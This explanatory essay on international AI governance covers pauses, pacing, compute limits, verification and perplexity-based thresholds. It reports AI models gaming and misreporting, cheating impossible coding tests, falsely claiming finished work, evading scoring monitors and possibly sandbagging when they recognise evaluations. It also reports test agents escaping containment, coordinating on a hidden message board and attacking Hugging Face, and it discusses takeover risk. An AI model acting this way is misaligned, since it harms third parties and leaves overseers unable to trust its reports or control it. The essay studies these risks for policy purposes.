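# International AI governance to gain time and enforce safety measures

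## What an international agreement on AI would be for

Under an international agreement on advanced AI, states would jointly limit how fast, or how far, developers may push the most capable AI systems, and each state could check that the others comply. Researchers have drafted such agreements, but no states have signed one. The drafts cover frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, and mostly do not restrict the everyday use of existing AI. Supporters want to gain time, chiefly for research on making AI safe, and to make safety measures binding on everyone who could break them, including governments and companies that would rather not adopt them.

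### How developers build a frontier model

Engineers train a frontier model rather than writing its behaviour by hand. They set up a network with adjustable values, called weights, and an automated process repeatedly adjusts these until the network does better on the text and tasks they feed it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for a halt to frontier development. They stress that engineers who build models this way cannot set a model's goals directly or say with any certainty why it made a given choice, though they can sometimes find patterns in the weights that go with a particular output.

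Developers measure the size of a training job in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025 that was near the frontier, took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A single H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit of computing power, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format usual for training, so it would need about 127 years to do the job alone. A thousand H100s at full speed would need about 46 days, and real training runs take longer because they never keep their chips at full speed. Scher and colleagues put the cost of sixteen H100s at roughly $500,000 in 2025, so a thousand would cost about $31 million, excluding the building and electricity. Frontier training therefore takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, which is why so many proposals start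 with the chips. However, running a finished model (inference) uses the same chips, so an inspector who finds a full data centre still has to work out what it is doing.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Present methods do this imperfectly. Users can still word requests to get output that developers tried to block, and models sometimes score well on a task through unintended tricks, which researchers call reward hacking. Scher and colleagues conclude that developers are not on track to align superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) before somebody builds it. This is a judgement, and experts disagree widely about the odds. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform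 people at every task.

Many of them consider the matter urgent because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same. The AI company Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code added to its codebase (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly for this reason (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He sees evidence that few outsiders can check, and his company gains when people believe its models are powerful. But if he is even partly right, safety researchers who work at human speed will fall further behind with each generation of models.

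### Why the two aims need each other

If only some frontier developers pause, they gain time only until the strongest developer outside the group catches up. After that, the world is back where it started, but with a less cautious developer in the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China paused together without making anyone else do so, the next actor would probably catch up in a couple of years. These 2025 estimates cover only the time needed to reach the existing frontier. The distance from there to superintelligence is unknown, so catching up need not mean immediate danger.

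Safety rules face the same problem. A developer that spends three months testing a model before training the next one loses three months to a rival that skips the tests. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma. Every company may prefer that all of them slow down rather than none, yet each is better off continuing whether or not its rivals stop. A promise does not change these incentives, but verification (the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement) can, provided the violations it detects are penalized. According to the experts Nolan cites, this is why companies want neutral, government-backed rules that apply to all of them simultaneously.

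An agreement that enforces safety measures also needs to gain time, because nobody yet has a set of measures that would make superintelligence safe. Today's best practice may not be good enough, even if a treaty bound every developer to it. Researchers need time to find better measures, and they have to use it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports restraint but disagrees with those who want safety researchers to drop technical work and campaign almost exclusively for a slowdown. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones, but he argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

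Supporters of an agreement disagree about how much restraint to ask for. A halt bans further advances at the frontier until stated conditions are met, and Scher and colleagues think the one they propose might have to last for decades. Pacing slows the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei says that under pacing companies would keep training models but take adequate time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, defines pacing slightly differently, as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear within a given jurisdiction. Under either definition the frontier still advances, so pacing would offer little reassurance to someone who believes that superintelligence would kill everyone.

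### Why national action falls short

A single government has considerable power over the companies on its own soil. Nolan reports that in the summer of 2026, American export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unavailable for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Washington did this with few published rules and no treaty. But those measures governed who could use finished American models. They did not slow laboratories in other countries, and any American official who considers going further faces the objection that a pause would give China the lead.

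The objection is strong against a pause by one country, but much weaker against a joint pause in which each side can see what the other is doing. Much of the dispute over international agreements is therefore about whether verification can work. Some people close to the industry think an agreement could start with only a few countries. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, has suggested that the United States and China would be enough to begin with. The AI Futures Project has followed an ambitious international plan with tentative proposals for American regulation. The two are compatible, because a country that has learned to pace its own companies has something to offer in a negotiation.

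Even an agreement that worked would have drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal would forgo beneficial AI capabilities, give up the American technological lead, impose losses on industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and open some paths to authoritarian abuse. The lost benefits could include medical cures. Amodei, who wants to slow down, mentions that his father died of a disease for which a cure came a few years later. Whether an agreement's benefits outweigh these drawbacks depends heavily on how likely one thinks catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues regard the case for an agreement as overwhelming if the probability is 10% or more. Someone who puts it far lower, or who expects ordinary engineering to fix misbehaviour as it appears, can reasonably reject such an agreement.

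### From the pause letter to "Pacing the Frontier"

The first call to reach a wide public was the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, 31,810 by the institute's count, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter combined the aims of gaining time and enforcing safety measures. The pause had to be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would oversee. The companies did not pause, and their governments did not impose a moratorium.

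On 22 October 2025, the same institute launched a second, more drastic statement (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with no fixed time limit, until there was broad scientific consensus on doing it "safely and controllably" and strong public support. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists supporters ranging from the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and the Duke of Sussex. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* put the number of signatories at over 50,000 soon after the launch, and the Future of Life Institute later listed 134,015. The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should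 develop superintelligence before scientists agree it is safe and controllable, though the result deserves some caution because the institute campaigns on the issue. The statement did not specify who would declare a consensus or who would stop a government that went ahead regardless. The MIRI draft is partly an attempt to answer those questions.

The debate has had a real incident to draw on since July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, a few of which may be impossible to solve. The models worked as a large number of agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, inside a closed test environment. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini,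 2026) describes the investigators' findings. Agents turned a file-sharing system into a message board, where about 1,200 of them exchanged some 70,000 messages. They then reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. The attack involved around 700 agents and peaked between 11 and 13 July. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that studied the transcripts, found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Early reports had said they were stealing the test answers, but the agents could already produce answers. Hugging Face contained the intrusion by itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible only on 20 July and published its account the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

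Nobody was hurt, and Amodei grants that the economic damage was minimal. He worries about the same behaviour from more capable agents. In September he wrote that within six to twelve months, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. That forecast could well be wrong, but it is already troubling that a leading company with every reason to keep its agents contained failed to do so and took a week to notice. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers doubt better security controls alone will prevent a repeat as agents become more capable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast that the breach had forced the company to pause its own training and, Axios reports, that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society can adapt.

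One week after OpenAI's disclosure, on 28 July, employees of the frontier companies published "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, and the number soon passed 1,200. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI unit. The letter asks only that Washington support international work on the technical means and institutions with which the world could "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. The signatories wanted slowing down to be possible because, they argued, no company or country can safely do it alone and the tools to do it together are missing. They did not ask any company to slow down now, or specify a speed limit, a date or a trigger for a slowdown. The letter does not mention Hugging Face, although the timing inevitably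 linked the two.

The open letter from AI lab employees was deliberately modest. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that people who disagree about the size of the danger could all sign a request to prepare, and that a stronger text would have lost many of them. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. By a count that Mowshowitz reproduces, which takes staff numbers from LinkedIn, only 9.8% of employees signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. Some critics saw the letter as the beginning of international tyranny, or as a bid for profit. Nate Soares of MIRI called it decent by the standards of 2024 but too soft, and asked what use "security measures" would be against machines that improve themselves.

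### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, there is no binding international limit on frontier AI development. Existing measures are voluntary or preliminary. For example, six American technology companies signed the White House Accord in September, and the US and China agreed that month on a dialogue and incident channel, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the newspaper, before the US and Chinese presidents met again in November, that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

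US President Donald Trump does not want an international agreement on AI. At the November summit in Shenzhen, he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he added that "we have to be careful", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Some members of Congress do want regulation. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called that same month for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

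Diplomats have also made little progress on weapons that select and attack targets without human control, a related and older problem. The UN secretary-general had wanted negotiations on a binding instrument to begin in 2026. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that states ended a week of talks in Geneva on 21 November by agreeing to spend two more years working on a possible accord.

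## How much time is needed, and for what

"Pacing the Frontier" does not specify how long a slowdown should last. A government that wants to negotiate one has to decide this first, because the length largely determines whose cooperation it needs. The United States might gain several months by slowing its own companies, but it cannot gain decades that way.

### From a year or two to several decades

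Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which is one of the shortest estimates. He thinks companies could use that time well because today's models are strong enough to deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers can study these problems directly. He writes that doing this with the models of 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He instead proposes speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also believes that developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. An estimate of one or two years makes sense only given the belief that AI can be built safely.

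The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, wants about a decade. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it presents as a recommendation and not a prediction, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the aim as spreading development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, describes the stages. In the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, they stop at about the level of the most brilliant humans. They then use huge numbers of these models for alignment work in guarded data centres, and go on to superintelligence only once they are confident in the result.

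MIRI wants to be ready for a halt of several decades. Scher and colleagues think that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race, but might also be too short, since nobody knows how hard alignment is. They prefer an agreement that allows a long halt, which world leaders could shorten if research went well.

All three numbers are guesses about how hard alignment will be, and they measure different things. Amodei means extra time before models become critically dangerous, the AI Futures Project means years of slow progress, and MIRI means years without progress at the frontier.

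A longer agreement brings risks of its own, and Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons to finish within a decade or two. Arms control agreements tend to collapse. The START nuclear treaties lasted for decades, until Russia suspended the last of them in 2023 and it expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A government could also hide a small share of its chips and, in somewhat more than ten years, use them to build an AI that gave it a decisive advantage. Training also gets cheaper over time, until a university laboratory could produce a dangerous model. Finally, delaying advanced AI delays any help it could give against pandemics or nuclear war. MIRI is also worried about cheaper training, so it would restrict research on better algorithms too. Scher and colleagues concede that even with those restrictions, their agreement might not last long enough.

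Illustrative figures from the AI Futures Project help show when extra time makes the world safer. Suppose that, at full speed, getting from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything takes 18 months, with a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over on the way. Suppose also that regulators could cut that risk to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, this would mean a risk of roughly 1% per company per month, which compounds to 40% after about 17 months if the monthly risks are independent. But after ten years at the same monthly risk, the total would be about 97%. Going slowly therefore helps only if the companies use the time to lower the monthly risk, or stop the risky work altogether.

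### What the time would be used for

Supporters want the extra time mainly for alignment research, but several other uses would compete for it, including defence against misuse. Scher and colleagues think that engineers may eventually be able to protect all critical computer systems from AI-assisted attacks, but that models capable of such attacks will probably arrive first. Delaying those models while engineers keep working would shorten the period in which systems are vulnerable to them.

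Governments would also need time. Scher and colleagues expect world leaders to want at least several years to deal with mass unemployment, the concentration of power and similar problems, even if alignment proves easy. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, add the task of distributing AI's benefits. Amodei wants time for public deliberation, because he thinks society must have a say in how people use the technology. It is hard to estimate how many years that would take, because there is no clear point at which a society has finished deliberating.

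A company that has to slow down will be tempted to spend the time preparing its next big advance. Auditors may struggle to check that its researchers are working on safety, because much research serves both safety and capabilities, and the company knows far more about the research than the auditors do. To address this, the AI Futures Project suggests requiring each company to spend a minimum share of its computing power on safety research and publish all of the results and most of the code. A company that used this share for capabilities research would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors.

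The minimum would start at about 5%, low enough that companies could do little harm by misusing all of it, and rise to perhaps 25% once the scheme was producing real safety work. The group admits that companies won't want to use their best algorithms in experiments they have to publish, so the research may be less relevant to the models that matter most. Embedded evaluators, whom Amodei would give access like an employee's, could also look at unpublished work.

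It is easier to confirm that a company is spending money on safety than that it is making progress. MIRI would judge progress by a years-long record of solved alignment problems, one of its suggested conditions for lifting the limits.

### What each level of cooperation gains

If the United States halted alone, the time gained would depend on how far behind China is and how quickly Chinese companies could catch up without new American models to learn from. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that such a halt would gain about six months, which is close to the existing gap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

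More recent measurements differ on whether Chinese models are falling further behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models and said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that the centre probably has a political agenda and that an independent index showed a fairly steady gap. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Chinese companies were catching up. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the institute put leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that the gap could reach nine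 months as export controls took effect, along with a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the output of a stronger one).

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index describes the gap between the US and China as "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, because Anthropic's top model led by only 2.7% in March. This need not contradict the other figures, since a small lead in test scores can still take months to make up. But according to the Stanford report, the two countries have also traded the lead several times since early 2025, whereas on Epoch AI's index every frontier model since 2023 has been American. The estimates in months are more useful for planning a pause, and most are between four and nine months.

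The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by four to eight months, but thinks a US halt would gain about a year. It argues that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, and that a halt would end the supply of both. It also points out that American companies cannot yet protect their models from theft by a determined foreign government, so if they race ahead, China might obtain superhuman AI right after they do. Slowing down to work on security could therefore give them a larger lead when it matters most.

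The United States could try to build a bigger lead first and slow down later. Amodei wants democracies to stay as far ahead as possible so they have room for pacing, and Anthropic credits export controls with helping to preserve their advantage in computing power. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that any lead will feel large enough. Several people in Washington said they would be more comfortable with pacing if the country were further ahead, but none could say clearly how far. Qian argues that they are responding more to fear of China than to the measured gap. If so, a wider gap will not persuade them to slow down.

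With China in the agreement, the deadline depends on the next most advanced developers outside it, which is why Scher and colleagues estimate a couple of years. Those developers could start from open-weight models, the best of which have lagged the closed frontier by an average of only four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Astral Codex Ten, however, says that no other country can do much with AI on its own, although Plan A also has the United States and China jointly controlling the supply of new chips.

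By these estimates, American pacing alone would gain at most one of the one to two years Amodei wants. Gaining the rest would require China's cooperation. For the decades MIRI wants, the two countries would also have to stop everyone else. The same is true of the ten years the AI Futures Project wants, if MIRI is right about how soon others would catch up.

### Whether alignment research would stall

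Since 2023, opponents of a pause have argued that safety researchers could not make good use of the extra time. Engineers get complicated systems right by testing them and correcting what goes wrong. A pause at GPT-4's level would have confined alignment researchers to models that the opponents thought developers could already align pretty well. The opponents pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no generally capable model to test. Researchers wrote a great deal of theory then, but the opponents think little of it has helped with later systems. They also thought alignment and capabilities research were almost inseparable, so it would be hard to stop one without hurting the other.

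This argument rests on some optimism about alignment. Engineers can read and change every weight in a network, which nobody can do with a brain, and opponents of a pause expected training to remove hidden plans that did not help a model do its task. They worried more about a sudden jump in capability, which could happen if a pause ended and companies began using several years of chip improvements all at once. They also expected that any pause in practice would leave out some countries, where less careful developers would carry on.

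The claim that developers could already align their models pretty well has not held up for later models. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites the developers' own tests. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 coding tasks that were impossible to complete, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. Alignment researchers would have enough work to fill a pause of a year or two in frontier development, because they still have to explain failures like these and the attack on Hugging Face.

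The old objection still counts against a halt that lasts for decades. Researchers might eventually learn all they can from today's models, which may differ from superintelligence as much as GPT-4 differed from today's agents. Scher and colleagues answer that the hardest alignment problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. On that view, developers cannot safely learn about those problems by trial and error, and a halt at least keeps them from trying.

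Pacing avoids much of the difficulty because researchers keep getting new models to study. The AI Futures Project agrees with the opponents that extra time is more useful when models are stronger, since the models can then help with the research. It therefore criticizes its own proposal for fixed limits on computing power, which would add most of the time early on, while models are still relatively weak.

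### What automated researchers have achieved

Stronger models have already begun to help with alignment research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more promising ideas than people to test them. They built AI agents that outperformed human researchers on one open problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

Anthropic followed this with a broader study in August 2026. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covered ten known problems, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open-weight model. Each attempt was limited to about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate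 program scored the results, and the agents learned from one another's scores and tried again for up to 48 hours.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 40% to 85% on a benchmark would have closed three quarters of its gap to 100%. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one of them. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and the researchers rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

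Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. On deception they averaged 85%, while methods from six experienced human researchers averaged 20%. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the comparison with people. The 28 researchers had at most eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher, so making that many attempts is cheap.

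In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to fix a stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. It closed 65% of the gap, nearly as much as the version Anthropic released, which closed 72%. AI would have to do this repeatedly if people were to rely on it to align its successors. However, the two models were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index, and the test covered the same ten problems.

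These results partly support both sides of the dispute over a pause. Methods that the agents developed on models with two to seven billion weights also worked on larger ones, so researchers do not always need a frontier model for their experiments. But the agents were far more capable than any model of 2023, and a lasting pause that year would have prevented anyone from building them. A pause that began now could allow them to keep running. Half an hour on one such chip uses roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, hundreds of thousands of times less than the training limit that MIRI proposes, although MIRI's proposed restrictions on AI research might still hinder the work.

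### Whether people could trust the results

Chen and colleagues deliberately picked problems that already had benchmarks. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, ask whether the next model is safe enough to use, a question that has no benchmark. In the plan they examine, AI agents help gather evidence that their successor is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. If the evidence is good enough, developers put the successor to work on the model after that. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this plan could end in disaster even if none of the agents tries to sabotage it.

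One reason is that developers train agents to produce work that people approve of. Training reduces the errors that reviewers catch, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would make, or rely on arguments that no human can follow.

Even if every experiment is sound, people can combine the evidence wrongly. Suppose that five tests each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous model. The chance that all five pass it is 1 in 100,000 if the tests are independent, but could be as high as 1 in 10 if they share a blind spot. AI agents with the same weights and training are especially likely to share blind spots, and they can produce so much research that reviewers may not notice how the results are connected. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such mistakes, but in alignment, developers might discover the mistake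 only after they had put a dangerous model to use.

In the August study, a monitoring program flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts by current agents. Most of the flagged agents had resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score, though a few had tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the flagged attempts were included in the reported results. Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring. They also expect harder failures to appear only when models work for days at a time, which would make experiments slower. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

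MIRI also argues that the first AIs that can do this research may not be clever enough to solve alignment for superintelligence, and that cleverer ones are more dangerous to build. Plan A tries to solve this problem by having developers keep the AIs in data centres they could not escape from, use AIs from other companies and countries to watch them, and allow years for the work. Astral Codex Ten accepts that these precautions would not contain a true superintelligence.

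Automation can therefore save a lot of time on problems that people already know how to measure. It helps much less with discovering new problems or deciding whether to trust a new model, and it may give human reviewers more to check. Amodei's year or two could be enough if reviewers can keep up. If they can't, governments that planned for two years would have to negotiate an extension just as the strongest models yet were nearly ready. MIRI's approach of agreeing on a long halt and ending it early would avoid that, but governments would have to accept before signing that the halt might last decades.

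## What to limit, and where to set the limit

Nobody can directly measure how dangerous an AI model is, so an agreement has to limit something that tends to rise with the danger and that outsiders can check. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) names training, inference and research as activities that authorities may have to restrict, depending on the state of AI capabilities. Other proposals would limit scores on tests, the use of new models in AI research, or the kinds of chip that factories may produce. Inspectors can count chips fairly well, but a chip count reveals little about what a model can do, and the tests that reveal more are easier to cheat.

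### Training compute

MIRI's draft agreement would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers could do smaller runs without approval. The upper limit is low by today's standards. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much compute to train, and gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, took about five times as much. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could do another training run that large.

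Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think the harm from setting it too high would be enormous. They also expect methods and data to improve before any agreement takes effect, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could by then be far more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2025. The parties could change both limits during the negotiations or afterwards.

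Compute is easier to check than most other quantities because inspectors can look for the chips. MIRI would back up its training limits by prohibiting anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's maximum, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a small group could hardly break the upper limit in secret. But the same chips would pass 10²² FLOP in 18 days and reach about 2 × 10²³ in a year, so the limit on chips would not prevent unapproved training in the monitored range, although such training would be illegal.

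Training compute is a rough guide to danger. Two developers who use the same amount can end up with very different models, and algorithmic progress gradually lets developers build more capable models under any fixed limit. Models can also do better on hard problems if they use more compute when answering, without any further training. Developers can add abilities through post-training, which is further training after the main run and may need comparatively little compute. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working inside the companies could probably check limits on post-training too. They would need to see code, work logs and internal messages, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

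A government could also regulate what companies do with their chips. The simplest option the AI Futures Project suggests is a temporary pause in which companies must use all their compute on inference for outside customers. They could keep selling access to their existing models but would have no compute left to improve them. Taken literally, the rule would also leave no compute for safety experiments, so it suits a short pause better than a long one. The group sees it as a stopgap until regulators have measures that allow training to resume.

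### Research on better methods

A developer that cannot train bigger models can still look for ways to train better ones. MIRI would therefore also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The second kind might include research on training large models on chips scattered across many small sites. The restrictions, which Scher and colleagues describe as narrowly targeted, would cover certain research related to machine learning and might expand later.

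A research ban would address one of the main causes of AI progress, but research can leave very little physical trace. Each attempt in Anthropic's August study of automated alignment research used about one five-thousandth of the compute that would trigger MIRI's monitoring. Someone looking for a better training method could run experiments of that size without coming near a compute limit, so inspectors would have to rely largely on interviews and whistleblowers.

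It would also be hard to decide what to ban. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about MIRI's treaty proposal, acknowledges that benign and dangerous AI activities are difficult to tell apart. Much research serves both safety and capabilities, so a broad ban could stop some of the safety work that the agreement is meant to gain time for. It would also restrict what scientists may study and publish, which many universities and governments would object to.

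Whether the ban on research is worth these drawbacks depends on how long the agreement has to last. If governments want only a year or two, they could set the training limit low enough that it would still work after some improvement in methods. Over several decades, better methods could make almost any training limit useless, so MIRI can't easily drop the ban.

### Pauses triggered by tests

Under a conditional pause, developers continue until a model shows an agreed capability, and then all of them stop until they meet agreed safety conditions. The trigger might be a model that can do a month of AI research without help. Governments that disagree about how close the danger is can sign the same agreement, because those who think it is far away expect developers to continue for years. They would also lose little by signing if they turned out to be right.

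If a model's capabilities are tested only after training, a model that fails already exists, and someone could steal it or secretly use it. The developer will also have spent a great deal of money on it and will have a strong incentive to dispute the result. Regulators would do better to set the threshold well below the capability they fear and to test models several times during training.

They would also have to make the tests hard to cheat. Risk assessments, testing and auditing are among the five principles that Amodei proposes for American legislation. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports them but doubts that they would bind a company determined to evade them. He points out that the major laboratories already test their models before release, but that these tests don't necessarily constrain them. He can't see how a law could specify a risk report that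 such a company would find hard to game, and he complains that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's AI law and another that it actually follows.

Models might also distort the test results. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects them to become more aware of being evaluated, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A model that recognises a test may behave better or deliberately do worse. If it hides a dangerous ability this way, the test will not trigger the pause.

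### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits that depend partly on a much simpler measurement. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict a huge body of data, and that other techniques mainly put this intelligence to use. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts. Engineers give the model a text that was not in its training data and divide the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, they record the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens with recorded probabilities p₁ to p_N, the score is

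log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower score means better predictions. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this score, so a log-perplexity of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2. At that level, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI has published its models' scores on its main evaluation set. GPT-3.5 reached about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 reached about 0.91 and could usefully reason step by step. The Free Press Journal reports that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and that a model at about 0.76 began to settle long-standing mathematical questions one after another. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. His main argument for the measure is that a fall in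 perplexity might warn developers of an ability that nobody has thought to test for, whereas a test for hacking can only detect hacking.

He proposes that developers commit not to cross a common limit until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone would be a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He fears that without a limit, AI could produce many fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027, too quickly for safety work to keep up.

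On 30 November 2026, OpenAI adopted much of this as policy. Its *People must remain in control of the future* proposes "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits would apply even to a perfectly aligned AI, because people might be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding. They could rise as safety techniques improve and human capabilities grow. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The conditions for passing the first one would concern monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. OpenAI does not quantify any threshold or say who would decide whether a developer had met the conditions.

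Perplexity is an attractive measure because it takes little compute to calculate and reflects improvements in methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes a member of METR, which evaluates AI models, who calls it a much better basis for pacing than compute alone. Much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently, which a limit on FLOP does not capture.

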